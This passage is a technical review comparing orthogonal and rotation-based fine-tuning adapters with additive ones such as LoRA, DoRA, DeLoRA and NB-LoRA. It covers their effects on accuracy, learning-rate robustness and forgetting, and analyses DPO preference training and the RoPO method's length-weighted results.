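Bini and colleagues conclude that energy matters less than Qiu and colleagues thought, and that the Euclidean distance between the learned transformation and the identity matters more. Their most direct evidence comes from multiplying Stable Diffusion's weights by random transformations of increasing size, without any training. Large random orthogonal matrices of the kind OFT uses ruined the generated images, even though such matrices leave the energy unchanged. ETHER and ETHER+ limit the distance from the identity, and their images stayed coherent even at the maximum distance.

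Training at high learning rates showed a similar pattern. OFT and the control ended up orders of magnitude further from the identity than ETHER and ETHER+, and their results deteriorated. ETHER+ worked well at rates spanning several orders of magnitude. This fits the earlier comparison, in which COFT, with its radius limit, kept working longer than plain OFT. DeLoRA, a later additive adapter from the same group as ETHER, also limits distance.

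The evidence against energy as the explanation is stronger than the evidence for distance. The unconstrained control differs from OFT in little except that it lacks the constraint, whereas ETHER+ differs from OFT in its limit on distance, number of parameters, use of both sides of the matrix and a learning rate 100 times higher. Using both sides clearly matters, because a one-sided ETHER+ scored only 0.618 on subject similarity. A limit on distance seems to prevent collapse, but it doesn't guarantee a good edit, since ETHER controls distance most strictly and did worst on that task.

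### One matrix that is both a reflection and a low-rank update

Applying a reflection to a whole weight matrix gives

HW = W − 2u(uᵀW).

Here u is a column and uᵀW is a row, so their product has rank one. A reflection is therefore also a rank-one LoRA update, with B = −2u and A = uᵀW. Ordinary LoRA can learn any A, but in a reflection u and W determine A, and this constraint preserves the angles.

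For the layer with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), choosing u = (0, 1) makes uᵀW the row (0, 0.8). The update then leaves w₁ unchanged and adds (0, −1.6) to w₂, which becomes (0.6, −0.8). The second neuron still has length 1 and is still 53.1° from the first. An additive low-rank update can therefore preserve a layer's geometry exactly if it is chosen from the right set.

Yuan, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation*, built a method on this overlap. Householder Reflection Adaptation (HRA) multiplies the weights by a chain of r reflections, each with its own learned vector. For two reflections, the product is

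(I − 2u₁u₁ᵀ)(I − 2u₂u₂ᵀ) = I − 2u₁u₁ᵀ − 2u₂u₂ᵀ + 4(u₁ᵀu₂)u₁u₂ᵀ.

Every term after I has u₁ or u₂ on its left, so the change has rank at most two. In general, a chain of r reflections equals I + UΓUᵀ, where the columns of U are the learned vectors and Γ is an r by r matrix computed from them. The new weights are W + UΓ(UᵀW), an additive update of rank at most r. They also equal an orthogonal matrix times W, because each reflection is orthogonal. The 30° rotation of the two-neuron layer is a chain of two reflections whose vectors are 15° apart, which is why the equivalent additive update has rank two.

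HRA preserves the neurons' lengths and the angles between them, as OFT does. Like LoRA, it also leaves the layer's response to most directions unchanged, since an input perpendicular to all r vectors produces the same output as before. It needs rd parameters, or 32,768 for a 4096 by 4096 matrix with r = 8, which is half of what LoRA needs at the same rank.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a penalty that pushes the r vectors toward being perpendicular to one another. The chain is orthogonal with or without it. Their main language experiment trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems:

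| | Trained parameters, % of model | GSM8K, % | MATH, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 14.6 | 2.5 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.25 | 50.2 | 7.8 |
| OFT, blocks of 16 | 0.13 | 50.1 | 8.4 |
| HRA, r = 16, no penalty | 0.06 | 52.1 | 8.1 |
| HRA, r = 32, no penalty | 0.12 | 55.8 | 9.0 |
| HRA, r = 32, best penalty | 0.12 | 56.3 | 9.3 |

HRA's lead of about six points on GSM8K is large, but it probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat. The LoRA and OFT scores are identical to those in the earlier butterfly paper, which suggests that Yuan and colleagues tuned their own method and took the others' results as published. HRA's scores also vary a lot between nearly identical settings. It scored 55.8% on GSM8K with no penalty and 53.6% with a negligible penalty of 10⁻⁸.

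Yuan and colleagues also measured forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics. The LoRA model's MMLU score fell from 45.92% to 40.60%, and the HRA model's fell to 41.20%. On Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the original model scored 74.11%, the LoRA model 71.27% and the HRA model 73.32%. Across five tests, they reported an overall decline of 6.03% for LoRA and 1.79% for HRA.

Much of that overall gap comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which the two models' scores differ by three problems. The MMLU result is more informative, and the model lost almost five points there even though every angle was preserved. HRA may still forget a little less than LoRA, but the difference can't be attributed to orthogonality because the comparison doesn't include a version of HRA without the constraint.

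### Removing the constraint in language models

Three other papers remove or loosen the constraint in language models. They measure accuracy after fine-tuning but do not directly test whether the constraint reduces forgetting.

The cleanest comparisons use PSOFT, a method that Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation*. PSOFT uses the SVD to split a weight matrix into its r strongest components and a remainder. It freezes both and trains an r by r orthogonal matrix that rotates only the strongest components. Because this matrix is small, it is easy to replace with an unconstrained one.

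Wu and colleagues removed the constraint when training Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics. At r = 248, the unconstrained version scored 61.26% on GSM8K with 12.1 million parameters, and the orthogonal version scored 61.18% with 6.0 million. When they used the saved parameters to increase r to 352, the orthogonal version reached 62.77%. Here the constraint helps by saving parameters, which is a different benefit from protecting knowledge. Adding a penalty that pulled the unconstrained matrix toward orthogonality didn't help on GSM8K, and a strong penalty lowered the score to 59.36%.

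In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on Llama-3.1-8B with r = 424. They compared PSOFT's matrix with an unconstrained matrix and with one whose rows had length 1 but could point in any direction. The table gives average accuracy on eight commonsense tests over three random seeds.

| Trained matrix | Learning rate 0.0004 | Learning rate 0.0008 |
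|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal (PSOFT) | 81.26 | 80.55 |
| Unconstrained | 80.95 | 81.20 |
| Rows of length 1 | 81.07 | 81.19 |

The orthogonal matrix is best at the lower rate and worst at the higher one, so a researcher who tried only one rate could have reported either result. The differences are also under one point. PSOFT's matrix was only approximately orthogonal, because it uses the same short series as OFTv2. In the trained adapters that Hu and colleagues inspected, it shrank some directions by up to 14%.

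Loosening the constraint has had mixed effects. In *Parameter Efficient Quasi-Orthogonal Fine-Tuning via Givens Rotation*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2024) built an orthogonal matrix from many rotations, each acting on two coordinates. They compared it with a looser version that allowed each rotation to become any two-by-two matrix but penalized columns that weren't perpendicular. On DeBERTaV3-base, the looser version averaged 89.35 on language-understanding tasks, compared with 88.78 for the strict version. The strict version did better on Llama-2-7B trained to follow instructions.

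Ma and colleagues suggest that a large model gains little from the extra freedom because it needs less adjustment, especially when fine-tuning resembles pretraining. That is plausible, but the two experiments differ in model and task as well as size. The looser version also had four times as many parameters, which could explain its lead on the smaller model.

Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of orthogonality separately from the effect of controlling the factors' size. They used StelLA, an adapter that adds a low-rank update to the weights and keeps the columns of its two outer factors perpendicular and of length 1. On Llama-3-8B, the adapter without these constraints averaged 84.54% on the eight commonsense tests. Fixing the columns' lengths raised the average to 86.65%, and making them perpendicular as well gave 86.56%. Leaving the factors unconstrained but applying strong weight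 decay, which shrinks them during training, gave 86.41%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from limiting the size of the factors, and making their columns perpendicular added nothing.

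## Adapters that separate the direction of an update from its size

If the distance the weights move matters more than the angles between neurons, an additive update with a controlled size might protect a model as well as a rotation does. The additive adapters DoRA and DeLoRA both use separate parameters for size and direction. DoRA applies this split to each neuron's weight vector, whereas DeLoRA applies it to the whole change in the weights.

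### Why LoRA changes both at once

LoRA replaces each neuron wᵢ with wᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is column i of BA. Doubling either B or A doubles every δᵢ, and this usually changes both the length and the direction of the neuron. In the two-neuron layer, adding (0, 0.5) to w₁ = (1, 0) turns it by 26.6° and lengthens it by 12%. With B doubled, the same neuron turns by 45° and lengthens by 41%. LoRA can turn a neuron without lengthening it, as a reflection does, but only if B and A produce a δᵢ that cancels the extra length.

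In *DoRA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned VL-BART, a model that handles images and text, and measured how much the columns of each query matrix had changed in direction and length at four points in training. The two changes tended to rise together with LoRA (a correlation of 0.83), but not with full fine-tuning (−0.62). The researchers suspect that learning direction and length at once is too hard for LoRA, but a correlation in one model can't show that this is why full fine-tuning is often more accurate.

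### DoRA learns a length for each neuron

DoRA divides each column of W₀ + BA by its length and multiplies it by a learned number mᵢ:

wᵢ′ = mᵢ (wᵢ + δᵢ) / ‖wᵢ + δᵢ‖.

Each mᵢ starts at the pretrained length ‖wᵢ‖ and B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the mᵢ add 4,096 parameters to the 65,536 in LoRA of rank 8.

DoRA multiplies each column of W₀ + BA by a positive number, which doesn't change the column's direction, so the angles between DoRA's neurons are exactly the angles between those columns. With the addition from the example and both lengths held at 1, DoRA gives w₁ = (0.894, 0.447) and leaves w₂ at (0.6, 0.8). The angle between them, 26.6°, and the hyperspherical energy are both the same as with LoRA. DoRA also puts no limit on BA, so it doesn't restrict how far training can turn a neuron. In one test on GPT-2 Large, *GAIN* (2026)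 found that DoRA forgot slightly more than LoRA at the same rank, 14.2% against 11.7%.

In the original DoRA paper, Liu and colleagues reported large accuracy gains over LoRA, but they adjusted DoRA's learning rate and took LoRA's settings, and some of its scores, from an earlier paper. On eight commonsense tests, the average rose from 74.7% with LoRA to 78.4% with DoRA on LLaMA-7B, and from 80.8% to 85.2% on LLaMA-3-8B. At rank 8 on LLaMA-7B, LoRA scored 40.7% and DoRA scored 78.0%.

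Tuning the learning rate for both methods removes most of the gap. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. It also searched over learning rates for LoRA and nine variants, and their best scores were within one or two points of one another. The table gives accuracy on mathematics for Gemma-3-1B at rank 128 with a batch size of 64, averaged over three runs.

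| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00063 | 0.0011 | 0.002 | 0.0036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 17.54 | 20.46 | 19.83 | 13.33 | 1.48 |
| DoRA | 17.66 | 20.82 | 19.87 | 13.53 | 1.52 |

DoRA and LoRA perform best at the same learning rate and also fail at the same one. DoRA had a small advantage at low ranks, about one point at rank 8. This is much smaller than the 37 points in the original paper, so LoRA's collapse in that paper probably had more to do with its training settings than with a missing length parameter.

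### DeLoRA limits the total change

Bini, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *DeLoRA*, normalize the update instead of the finished neurons. The product BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices bₖaₖ, where bₖ is a column of B and aₖ is a row of A. DeLoRA divides each by its size and scales the sum by one learned strength, λ, for each weight matrix:

ΔW = (λ‖W₀‖/r) Σ bₖaₖ / (‖bₖ‖‖aₖ‖), summed over k = 1 to r.

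The size of bₖaₖ, measured as the square root of its summed squared entries, is ‖bₖ‖‖aₖ‖. Each term in the sum is divided by this product, so it has size 1. By the triangle inequality, the sum of r such terms has size at most r. Multiplying by the factor in front, λ‖W₀‖/r, gives ‖ΔW‖ ≤ λ‖W₀‖, whatever the learning rate. The update reaches this limit only if all r components are identical. If they are perpendicular to one another, its size is λ‖W₀‖/√r, which is a quarter of the limit at rank 16.

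Limiting how far the weights can move doesn't preserve the angles between neurons. In the two-neuron layer, ‖W₀‖ is 1.414, so a rank-one DeLoRA update with λ = 0.354 can move the weights by up to 0.5. Choosing bₖ = (0, 1) and aₖ = (1, 0) adds (0, 0.5) to w₁, which halves the angle as before. The same limit rules out the 30° rotation, which preserves every angle but moves the weights by 0.732.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than the formula suggests. DeLoRA can't start with B at zero, because it would have to divide by zero. It starts from a random update and subtracts a frozen copy of that update from the pretrained weights. The total change is the difference between two matrices, so its limit is twice as large if λ stays at its starting value. Training can also raise the limit, because λ is trainable. Bini and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the weights did not diverge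 in their experiments.

### How well DeLoRA works

The first row of the table comes from fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 30 particular subjects, and the other rows come from fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to follow instructions. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| | OFT | LoRA | DoRA | DeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject similarity (DINO) | 0.652 | 0.686 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
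| MMLU, % | – | 43.61 | 43.24 | 44.21 |
| ARC, % | – | 46.16 | 47.18 | 47.70 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer, % | – | 28.76 | 29.01 | 29.62 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers, % | – | 42.21 | 43.47 | 44.14 |

On images, the three additive methods are practically tied. OFT's lower score is weak evidence about rotation because it comes from the earlier ETHER paper, whereas Bini and colleagues ran a new search over settings for the other three. DeLoRA has the highest language scores in the table, but it leads the runner-up by less than one point each time, and both ETHER and ETHER+ scored higher on MMLU. LoRA's language scores also come from the earlier paper, while DoRA and DeLoRA used the settings that averaged best on these same tests. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, DeLoRA averaged 85.6 with RoBERTa-base and LoRA averaged 84.7.

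DeLoRA's clearer advantage is its tolerance of high learning rates. Bini and colleagues raised each method's learning rate on the subject task. LoRA and DoRA had deteriorated by the time the rate reached four times its usual value, while DeLoRA held up as well as ETHER+. They also froze DoRA's lengths at their pretrained values, which made almost no difference at the usual rate (0.002 on subject similarity). At high rates, the weights moved even further than with ordinary DoRA. Fixed lengths barely limit how far the weights can move, as the 180° rotation showed.

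In long training runs, LoRA's and DoRA's weights kept moving away from the pretrained ones. Both methods gave their best results at around 1,000 to 1,400 steps, after which their weights moved too far. DeLoRA's weights quickly reached a certain distance and stayed there, and its sample images remained cleaner than LoRA's. The evidence here consists of distance curves and example images, without scores for the later steps.

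In DeLoRA's ablation, which used only three subjects, scaling the update by ‖W₀‖ helped more than normalization did. Adding normalization to LoRA raised subject similarity from 0.674 to 0.682. Scaling by ‖W₀‖, which lets layers with larger weights change more, raised it further to 0.701. A rotation already changes weights in proportion to their size, because it moves a long neuron further than a short one. Additive methods may therefore be able to gain some of what looks like an advantage of multiplying weights.

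### A tighter limit

In *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025) introduced NB-LoRA, an additive adapter whose update starts at exactly zero and can't exceed a fixed size δ. At rank one, the update is 2δba, where b is a column and a is a row satisfying ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² = 1. Since 2‖a‖‖b‖ can't exceed ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², the update's size can't exceed δ. Training starts with b = 0, so the update is zero. The constraint then gives a length 1, so b receives a substantial gradient from the first step. At higher ranks, a version of the Cayley transform enforces the same condition. This transform makes the update's factors orthogonal but does not rotate the pretrained weights.

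The method can limit the update's largest singular value (the spectral norm) or the sum of its singular values (the nuclear norm). The table gives GSM8K accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B after training on mathematics.

| Rank | Learning rate | LoRA | NB-LoRA, spectral limit | NB-LoRA, nuclear limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0001 | 52.8 | 57.7 | 57.8 |
| 128 | 0.0005 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 59.7 |
| 128 | 0.001 | failed | 60.0 | 59.2 |
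| 16 | 0.0001 | 43.2 | 47.9 | 49.4 |
| 16 | 0.0005 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 55.6 |

At rank 128, the limit clearly makes training more robust, and the best score is also about two points higher. At rank 16, LoRA doesn't fail at any of these learning rates and has the highest score, 57.5%. On LLaMA-3-70B, NB-LoRA's best score is 87.1%, compared with 86.2% for LoRA, and it still scores 83.3% at a learning rate of 0.0005, where LoRA fails.

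The limit probably doesn't explain the gains at the lowest learning rate, where LoRA is unlikely to move too far. Wang and colleagues point to the larger starting gradients instead. In ordinary LoRA, B starts at zero and A is small, so A gets no gradient at first and B gets only a weak one.

They also tested forgetting, using a vision model trained to classify ImageNet photographs. After LoRA or DoRA fine-tuning on pictures of house numbers, its ImageNet accuracy fell from around 80% to below 10%. NB-LoRA learned the new task about as well and kept high ImageNet accuracy when its limit was a tenth of the pretrained matrix's nuclear norm. Stopping LoRA early wouldn't have solved the problem, because the model lost its old ability before it had fully learned the new task. This is good evidence that an additive update can avoid severe forgetting without preserving any angles. It doesn't show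 whether a rotation would have done as well or better, because the methods they discuss in this test don't include one.

### Whether separate parameters merely suit the optimizer

These adapters might also work better because their parameters are easier to train. Separating direction from length predates LoRA. In *Weight Normalization*, Salimans and Kingma (2016) wrote each neuron as w = gv/‖v‖, where g is a learned length and v is a learned vector that sets the direction. Any nonzero neuron can be written this way, so the method doesn't limit which networks training can reach. It doesn't preserve any angles either, yet it sped up training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the normalized network trained well at a learning rate of 0.003, while the ordinary one did best at 0.0003. Their final errors were almost identical, at 8.46% and 8.43%.

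Their explanation is that the gradient for v is perpendicular to v, so each plain gradient step makes v longer. A longer v turns less at the next step. If the learning rate is too high, v grows until the steps are small enough.

Li and colleagues point out that methods that can reach the same weights can still train differently, because the choice of parameters affects how a gradient step moves the weights. Sometimes, though, an apparent improvement is only a change of settings. They prove that, under the Adam optimizer with some conditions on its settings, LoRA+, which trains B at a higher learning rate than A, follows exactly the same path as plain LoRA with a larger scaling factor.

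For DoRA, this explanation has mixed support. Liu and colleagues cite the same gradient argument, but to save memory they treat ‖wᵢ + δᵢ‖ as a constant when computing gradients, which restores the gradient's component along the neuron. Accuracy didn't change on VL-BART and changed by only 0.2 points on LLaMA-7B, so removing that component can't be what makes DoRA work. Training the length separately could still help, although freezing it barely hurt results in the image test. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) hypothesizes that separating length from direction explains DoRA's gains of 0.6 and 0.08 points on GSM8K.

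The explanation fits DeLoRA better. Its formula normalizes every bₖ and aₖ just as weight normalization does v, so these vectors should also grow longer and turn more slowly when the learning rate is too high. DeLoRA's robustness could come from this effect, from the limit on distance, or from both. One could test this by training ordinary LoRA and shrinking BA after any step that takes it past DeLoRA's limit. If LoRA then tolerates high learning rates as well as DeLoRA does, the limit alone is enough to produce the robustness.

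Testing whether preserving the angles between neurons protects pretrained knowledge requires a different experiment. One would train two adapters with the same kind of separate size parameter, only one of which preserves these angles, and tune the learning rate for each. The finished models would be compared when they score equally well on the target task and have moved equally far from the pretrained weights. The distances need to match because the size of an update affects accuracy by itself. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that larger updates generally improve LoRA's results, though less reliably at high ranks. If preserving angles protects knowledge, the model that preserved them should forget less. If the separate parameters only make training easier, both models should forget the same amount.

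Nobody appears to have run this experiment. The closest is Hu and colleagues' test of StelLA, in which strong weight decay gave nearly the same accuracy as constrained factors. That test did not measure forgetting or the angles between the model's neurons.

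## Preference training with rotated weights

Preference training is closer to a behavioral edit than most of the experiments described so far, because it changes which of several possible answers a model tends to give. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, applied rotation to preference training in a method called RoPO (weights-rotated preference optimization). RoPO rotates a layer's neurons together and also learns a length for each one. They compared it with LoRA and DoRA, which also learns a length for each neuron but changes directions by addition.

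### How DPO can succeed by suppressing answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt x. People, or another model, preferred the chosen answer y₁ to the rejected answer y₂. A frozen copy of the model from before this training serves as a reference. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β [log π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀ is the same probability under the reference, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

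The formula comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a high reward while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to the reference. The best model π for a given reward r satisfies r(x, y) = β log π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) + β log Z(x), where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO doesn't need a separate reward model because the Z terms cancel in this subtraction.

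The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. Suppose β = 0.1, and training makes the chosen answer half as likely as before and the rejected answer a thousand times less likely. The difference is 6.21 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.430, even though the model is now less likely to give the chosen answer. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) also notes that the margin can grow while both answers lose probability.

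A low β makes this worse. For the formula to assign a 90% preference to the chosen answer, the ratio of its probability to the rejected answer's has to grow by a factor of 9^(1/β), which is about 1,500 at β = 0.3 and 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. Small changes can produce even the larger factor, because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, the word pieces that a model produces one at a time. Making each token in a 200-token rejected answer about 10% less likely is enough. But the loss never reaches zero, so if people always prefer the same answer in a pair, training keeps increasing the ratio. A variant called IPO aims for a fixed margin instead.

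Yang and colleagues attribute the suppression to the fact that the chosen answer's probability can't exceed 1, so the easiest way to increase the ratio is to push the rejected answer's probability toward 0. In practice, probabilities are far below that limit, since a 200-token answer with probability one half per token has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. The suppression still seems to be real. In a revised version of the work, *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Jia and colleagues tracked held-out pairs during DPO training and found that the margin grew because the rejected answers lost more probability than the chosen ones.

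Suppressing an answer also suppresses its good parts, including the token that ends it. Yang and colleagues think this is why models trained with DPO often write long, repetitive answers.

### The pilot experiment on energy

Yang and colleagues suspected that this damage was related to the angles between neurons. In a pilot experiment, they trained models with DPO at several values of β and summed the absolute changes in hyperspherical energy across layers. The total change was generally larger at lower values of β. At β = 0.1, the energy fluctuated in the low layers and rose in the middle and high layers, most clearly in the attention query and value matrices.

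This correlation has an obvious alternative explanation. A lower β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the weights probably move further, which would raise almost any measure of change. Yang and colleagues didn't compare energy with the distance the weights moved. In the 2025 version, they add that ordinary supervised training lowered the energy in some layers where DPO raised it. Distance alone wouldn't explain why the energy changed in opposite directions, so this is better evidence that DPO changes the neurons' arrangement in a particular way. It still doesn't show that the rearrangement causes the long answers or the forgetting.

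### Building the rotation from pairs of coordinates

RoPO builds its orthogonal matrix from Givens rotations. A Givens rotation turns two coordinates by an angle θ and leaves all the others unchanged:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ cos θ + xⱼ sin θ
xⱼ′ = −xᵢ sin θ + xⱼ cos θ.

Many of these rotations can be applied at once if no two share a coordinate. One sparse matrix rotates the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on, and another rotates 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on. Together they have d − 1 angles for d coordinates. RoPO multiplies four such matrices, alternating between the two pairings, with 2(d − 1) trained angles in total. It calls the last two "reverse" rotations because their formula has the opposite sign.

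Yang and colleagues say that this arrangement covers every angle. They rely on a theorem from Ma and colleagues that d − 1 suitably chosen Givens rotations can turn any vector into any other of the same length. But RoPO pairs only neighboring coordinates, and its four rounds of mixing can spread a coordinate over at most eight adjacent ones. It therefore can't turn a vector that points along coordinate 1 into one that points along coordinate 100. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, RoPO's 8,190 angles are also far too few to produce every rotation of the whole layer.

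RoPO also trains a magnitude vector m, with one number for each neuron. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, it trains 12,286 parameters in total, compared with 32,768 for rank-4 LoRA and 131,072 for rank-16 LoRA.

### Which side the rotation acts on

In the 2024 preprint, Yang and colleagues write the layer as h = m·(RW₀)x. On a literal reading, R rotates the layer's outputs, which would change the angles that RoPO is meant to preserve.

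The same paper, however, defines the neurons as the columns of W₀ and computes the energy from those columns. That fits OFT's convention, z = Wᵀx, which Yang and colleagues use in 2025:

z = m·(RŴ₀)ᵀx = m·Ŵ₀ᵀ(Rᵀx),

where Ŵ₀ is W₀ with every column scaled to length 1. Here the rotation acts on the input, and the angles between neurons stay the same.

The parameter count also suggests that the experiments rotated the inputs of the weight matrices. Yang and colleagues report that RoPO trains 0.0086% of the model's parameters. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and its value matrices have 4,096 inputs but only 1,024 outputs. Rotating the inputs of the query and value matrices takes 688,000 parameters including the magnitudes, which is 0.0086% of 8.03 billion. Rotating the outputs would take about 0.006%. The formula in the preprint is therefore probably missing a transpose.

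RoPO is therefore a version of re-scaled OFT that builds R differently. Unlike a pure rotation, it can change the singular values. For example, rotating the two-neuron layer by 30° and then doubling the first neuron gives (1.732, 1) and (0.120, 0.993). The neurons are still 53.1° apart, but the singular values change from 1.265 and 0.632 to 2.103 and 0.761.

### Results on following instructions

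Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on the UltraChat dataset to follow instructions, then trained them with each preference method on UltraFeedback, a set of ranked answers. A GPT-4 model compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on three benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions), Arena-Hard (500) and MT-Bench (80). The table gives length-weighted win rates in percent. The DPO runs updated all the weights, with β = 0.1, and the other three methods used the DPO loss with an adapter.

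| | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, MT-Bench | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Llama, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.15 | 5.40 | 12.81 | 7.54 | 8.70 | 14.10 |
| DPO | 10.19 | 14.71 | 14.78 | 10.75 | 15.35 | 20.86 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.01 | 11.21 | 15.98 | 10.53 | 14.34 | 12.14 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 10.01 | 11.63 | 17.71 | 10.04 | 16.50 | 13.40 |
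| DoRA, rank 4 | 10.59 | 14.88 | 17.03 | 9.03 | 15.49 | 20.70 |
| RoPO | 13.03 | 15.85 | 22.84 | 11.38 | 18.63 | 26.20 |

RoPO scores highest in every column and trains the fewest parameters. MT-Bench, where the gaps look largest, has only 80 questions, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

The learning rate was 0.001 for RoPO and 0.00002 for LoRA and DoRA, a fiftyfold difference. Rotation usually needs a higher rate, but Yang and colleagues show no results for LoRA at other rates. RoPO's lead over the additive adapters may therefore shrink with better tuning, as DoRA's lead over LoRA did.

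### What the length weighting does

GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher when it acts as a judge. To correct for this, Yang and colleagues multiply each model's win rate by the average length of GPT-4's answers divided by the average length of the model's own. A model whose answers are twice as long as another model's has to win twice as often to get the same score.

GPT-4's answers are the same for every method, so multiplying a weighted score by the model's answer length recovers the relative order of the original win rates. These are the results for Mistral on MT-Bench:

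| | Average length | Weighted win rate, % | Unweighted win rate, RoPO = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,591 | 14.78 | 106 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 996 | 17.71 | 80 |
| DoRA, rank 4 | 953 | 17.03 | 73 |
| RoPO | 968 | 22.84 | 100 |

Without the weighting, DPO beats RoPO by 6% instead of losing by a third. DPO also leads by 1% and 6% on Mistral's other two benchmarks. On Llama, DPO leads by 2% on AlpacaEval 2, but RoPO still wins clearly on the other two benchmarks. The weighting barely affects the comparison with LoRA and DoRA, whose answers are about as long as RoPO's.

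It is reasonable to correct for length so that padding doesn't raise a score, but dividing by length treats all extra length as padding, and a longer answer is sometimes better. The 2025 version also reports AlpacaEval 2's own length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if the answers were equally long. On Mistral, RoPO scores 11.4%, DPO 9.7% and LoRA of rank 4 6.2%. RoPO therefore still leads DPO on this benchmark under a better correction, by 1.7 points compared with 2.8 in the preprint.

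### How much the models forgot

To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B on eight commonsense datasets until it stopped improving. They then trained it on instructions and preferences, and tested it again on the commonsense questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | After commonsense training | DPO | IPO | LoRA, rank 16 | RoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 74.22 | 72.97 | 74.92 | 74.43 | 74.50 |
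| PIQA | 86.72 | 86.89 | 88.03 | 88.03 | 88.03 |
| SIQA | 80.45 | 79.89 | 81.36 | 80.91 | 81.43 |
| HellaSwag | 93.98 | 93.93 | 94.32 | 94.35 | 94.57 |
| WinoGrande | 85.95 | 85.71 | 86.03 | 86.03 | 86.26 |
| ARC, easy | 90.15 | 88.37 | 90.40 | 90.19 | 89.98 |
| ARC, challenge | 80.46 | 78.67 | 80.65 | 80.29 | 81.72 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.40 | 84.26 | 85.00 | 85.60 | 86.93 |
| Average | 85.04 | 83.84 | 85.09 | 84.97 | 85.43 |

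RoPO's average is 1.59 points above DPO's and LoRA's is 1.13 points above DPO's, so LoRA gets about 70% of RoPO's gain without preserving any angles. IPO does slightly better than LoRA while training all the weights, so changing the loss can also prevent the forgetting. However, IPO's win rates are well below RoPO's.

That leaves RoPO 0.46 points ahead of LoRA. Most of this comes from OpenBookQA and the harder half of ARC, where RoPO leads by more than a point. The difference may be real, but the table gives only one score per method and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that RoPO retained the knowledge encoded in the angles between neurons. Another possible explanation is that RoPO changed the model less because it trained less than a tenth as many parameters.

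The test also mixes forgetting of knowledge with forgetting of the answer format. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell to 25.27% under R-DPO, a variant of DPO that penalizes length. This is well below chance. When Yang and colleagues read the weaker models' answers, they found that some gave the content of an option instead of choosing one, or amounted to "I don't know." A model that answers this way has lost the expected format but may retain the knowledge.

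In a second test in the 2025 version, which used preference training on mathematics, LoRA again prevented most of the accuracy loss on ARC, and RoPO prevented more. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 57.2% with DPO, 58.2% with LoRA and 58.7% with RoPO. On GSM8K, which tests mathematics, RoPO matched DPO at 77.3% and LoRA scored 76.8%.

Comparing RoPO with DoRA could help isolate the value of preserving angles, because both learn a length for each neuron. But neither version of the work includes DoRA in its tests of forgetting or matches the two methods by how far they move the weights.

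### What happens without the magnitudes

Yang and colleagues also trained four altered versions of RoPO. The second column shows the average drop in weighted win rate across the two models and three benchmarks.

| Version | Average loss, points | Mistral, MT-Bench | Llama, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RoPO | – | 22.84 | 26.20 |
| No magnitude vector | 5.4 | 13.28 | 16.28 |
| Half as many rotations | 6.8 | 11.99 | 14.75 |
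| Rotation on the other side of W₀ | 2.5 | 18.10 | 26.11 |
| All rotations in the same direction | 1.9 | 21.96 | 22.70 |

Without the magnitude vector, RoPO is a pure rotation, and it scores below rank-16 LoRA in four of the six comparisons and below ordinary DPO in all six. RoPO's advantage in these experiments therefore depends on letting neurons change length, which strict OFT forbids. Part of the drop may come from having fewer parameters, since the magnitudes make up about a quarter of RoPO's total on these models. But a pure rotation also can't change neuron lengths, as LoRA and ordinary DPO can.

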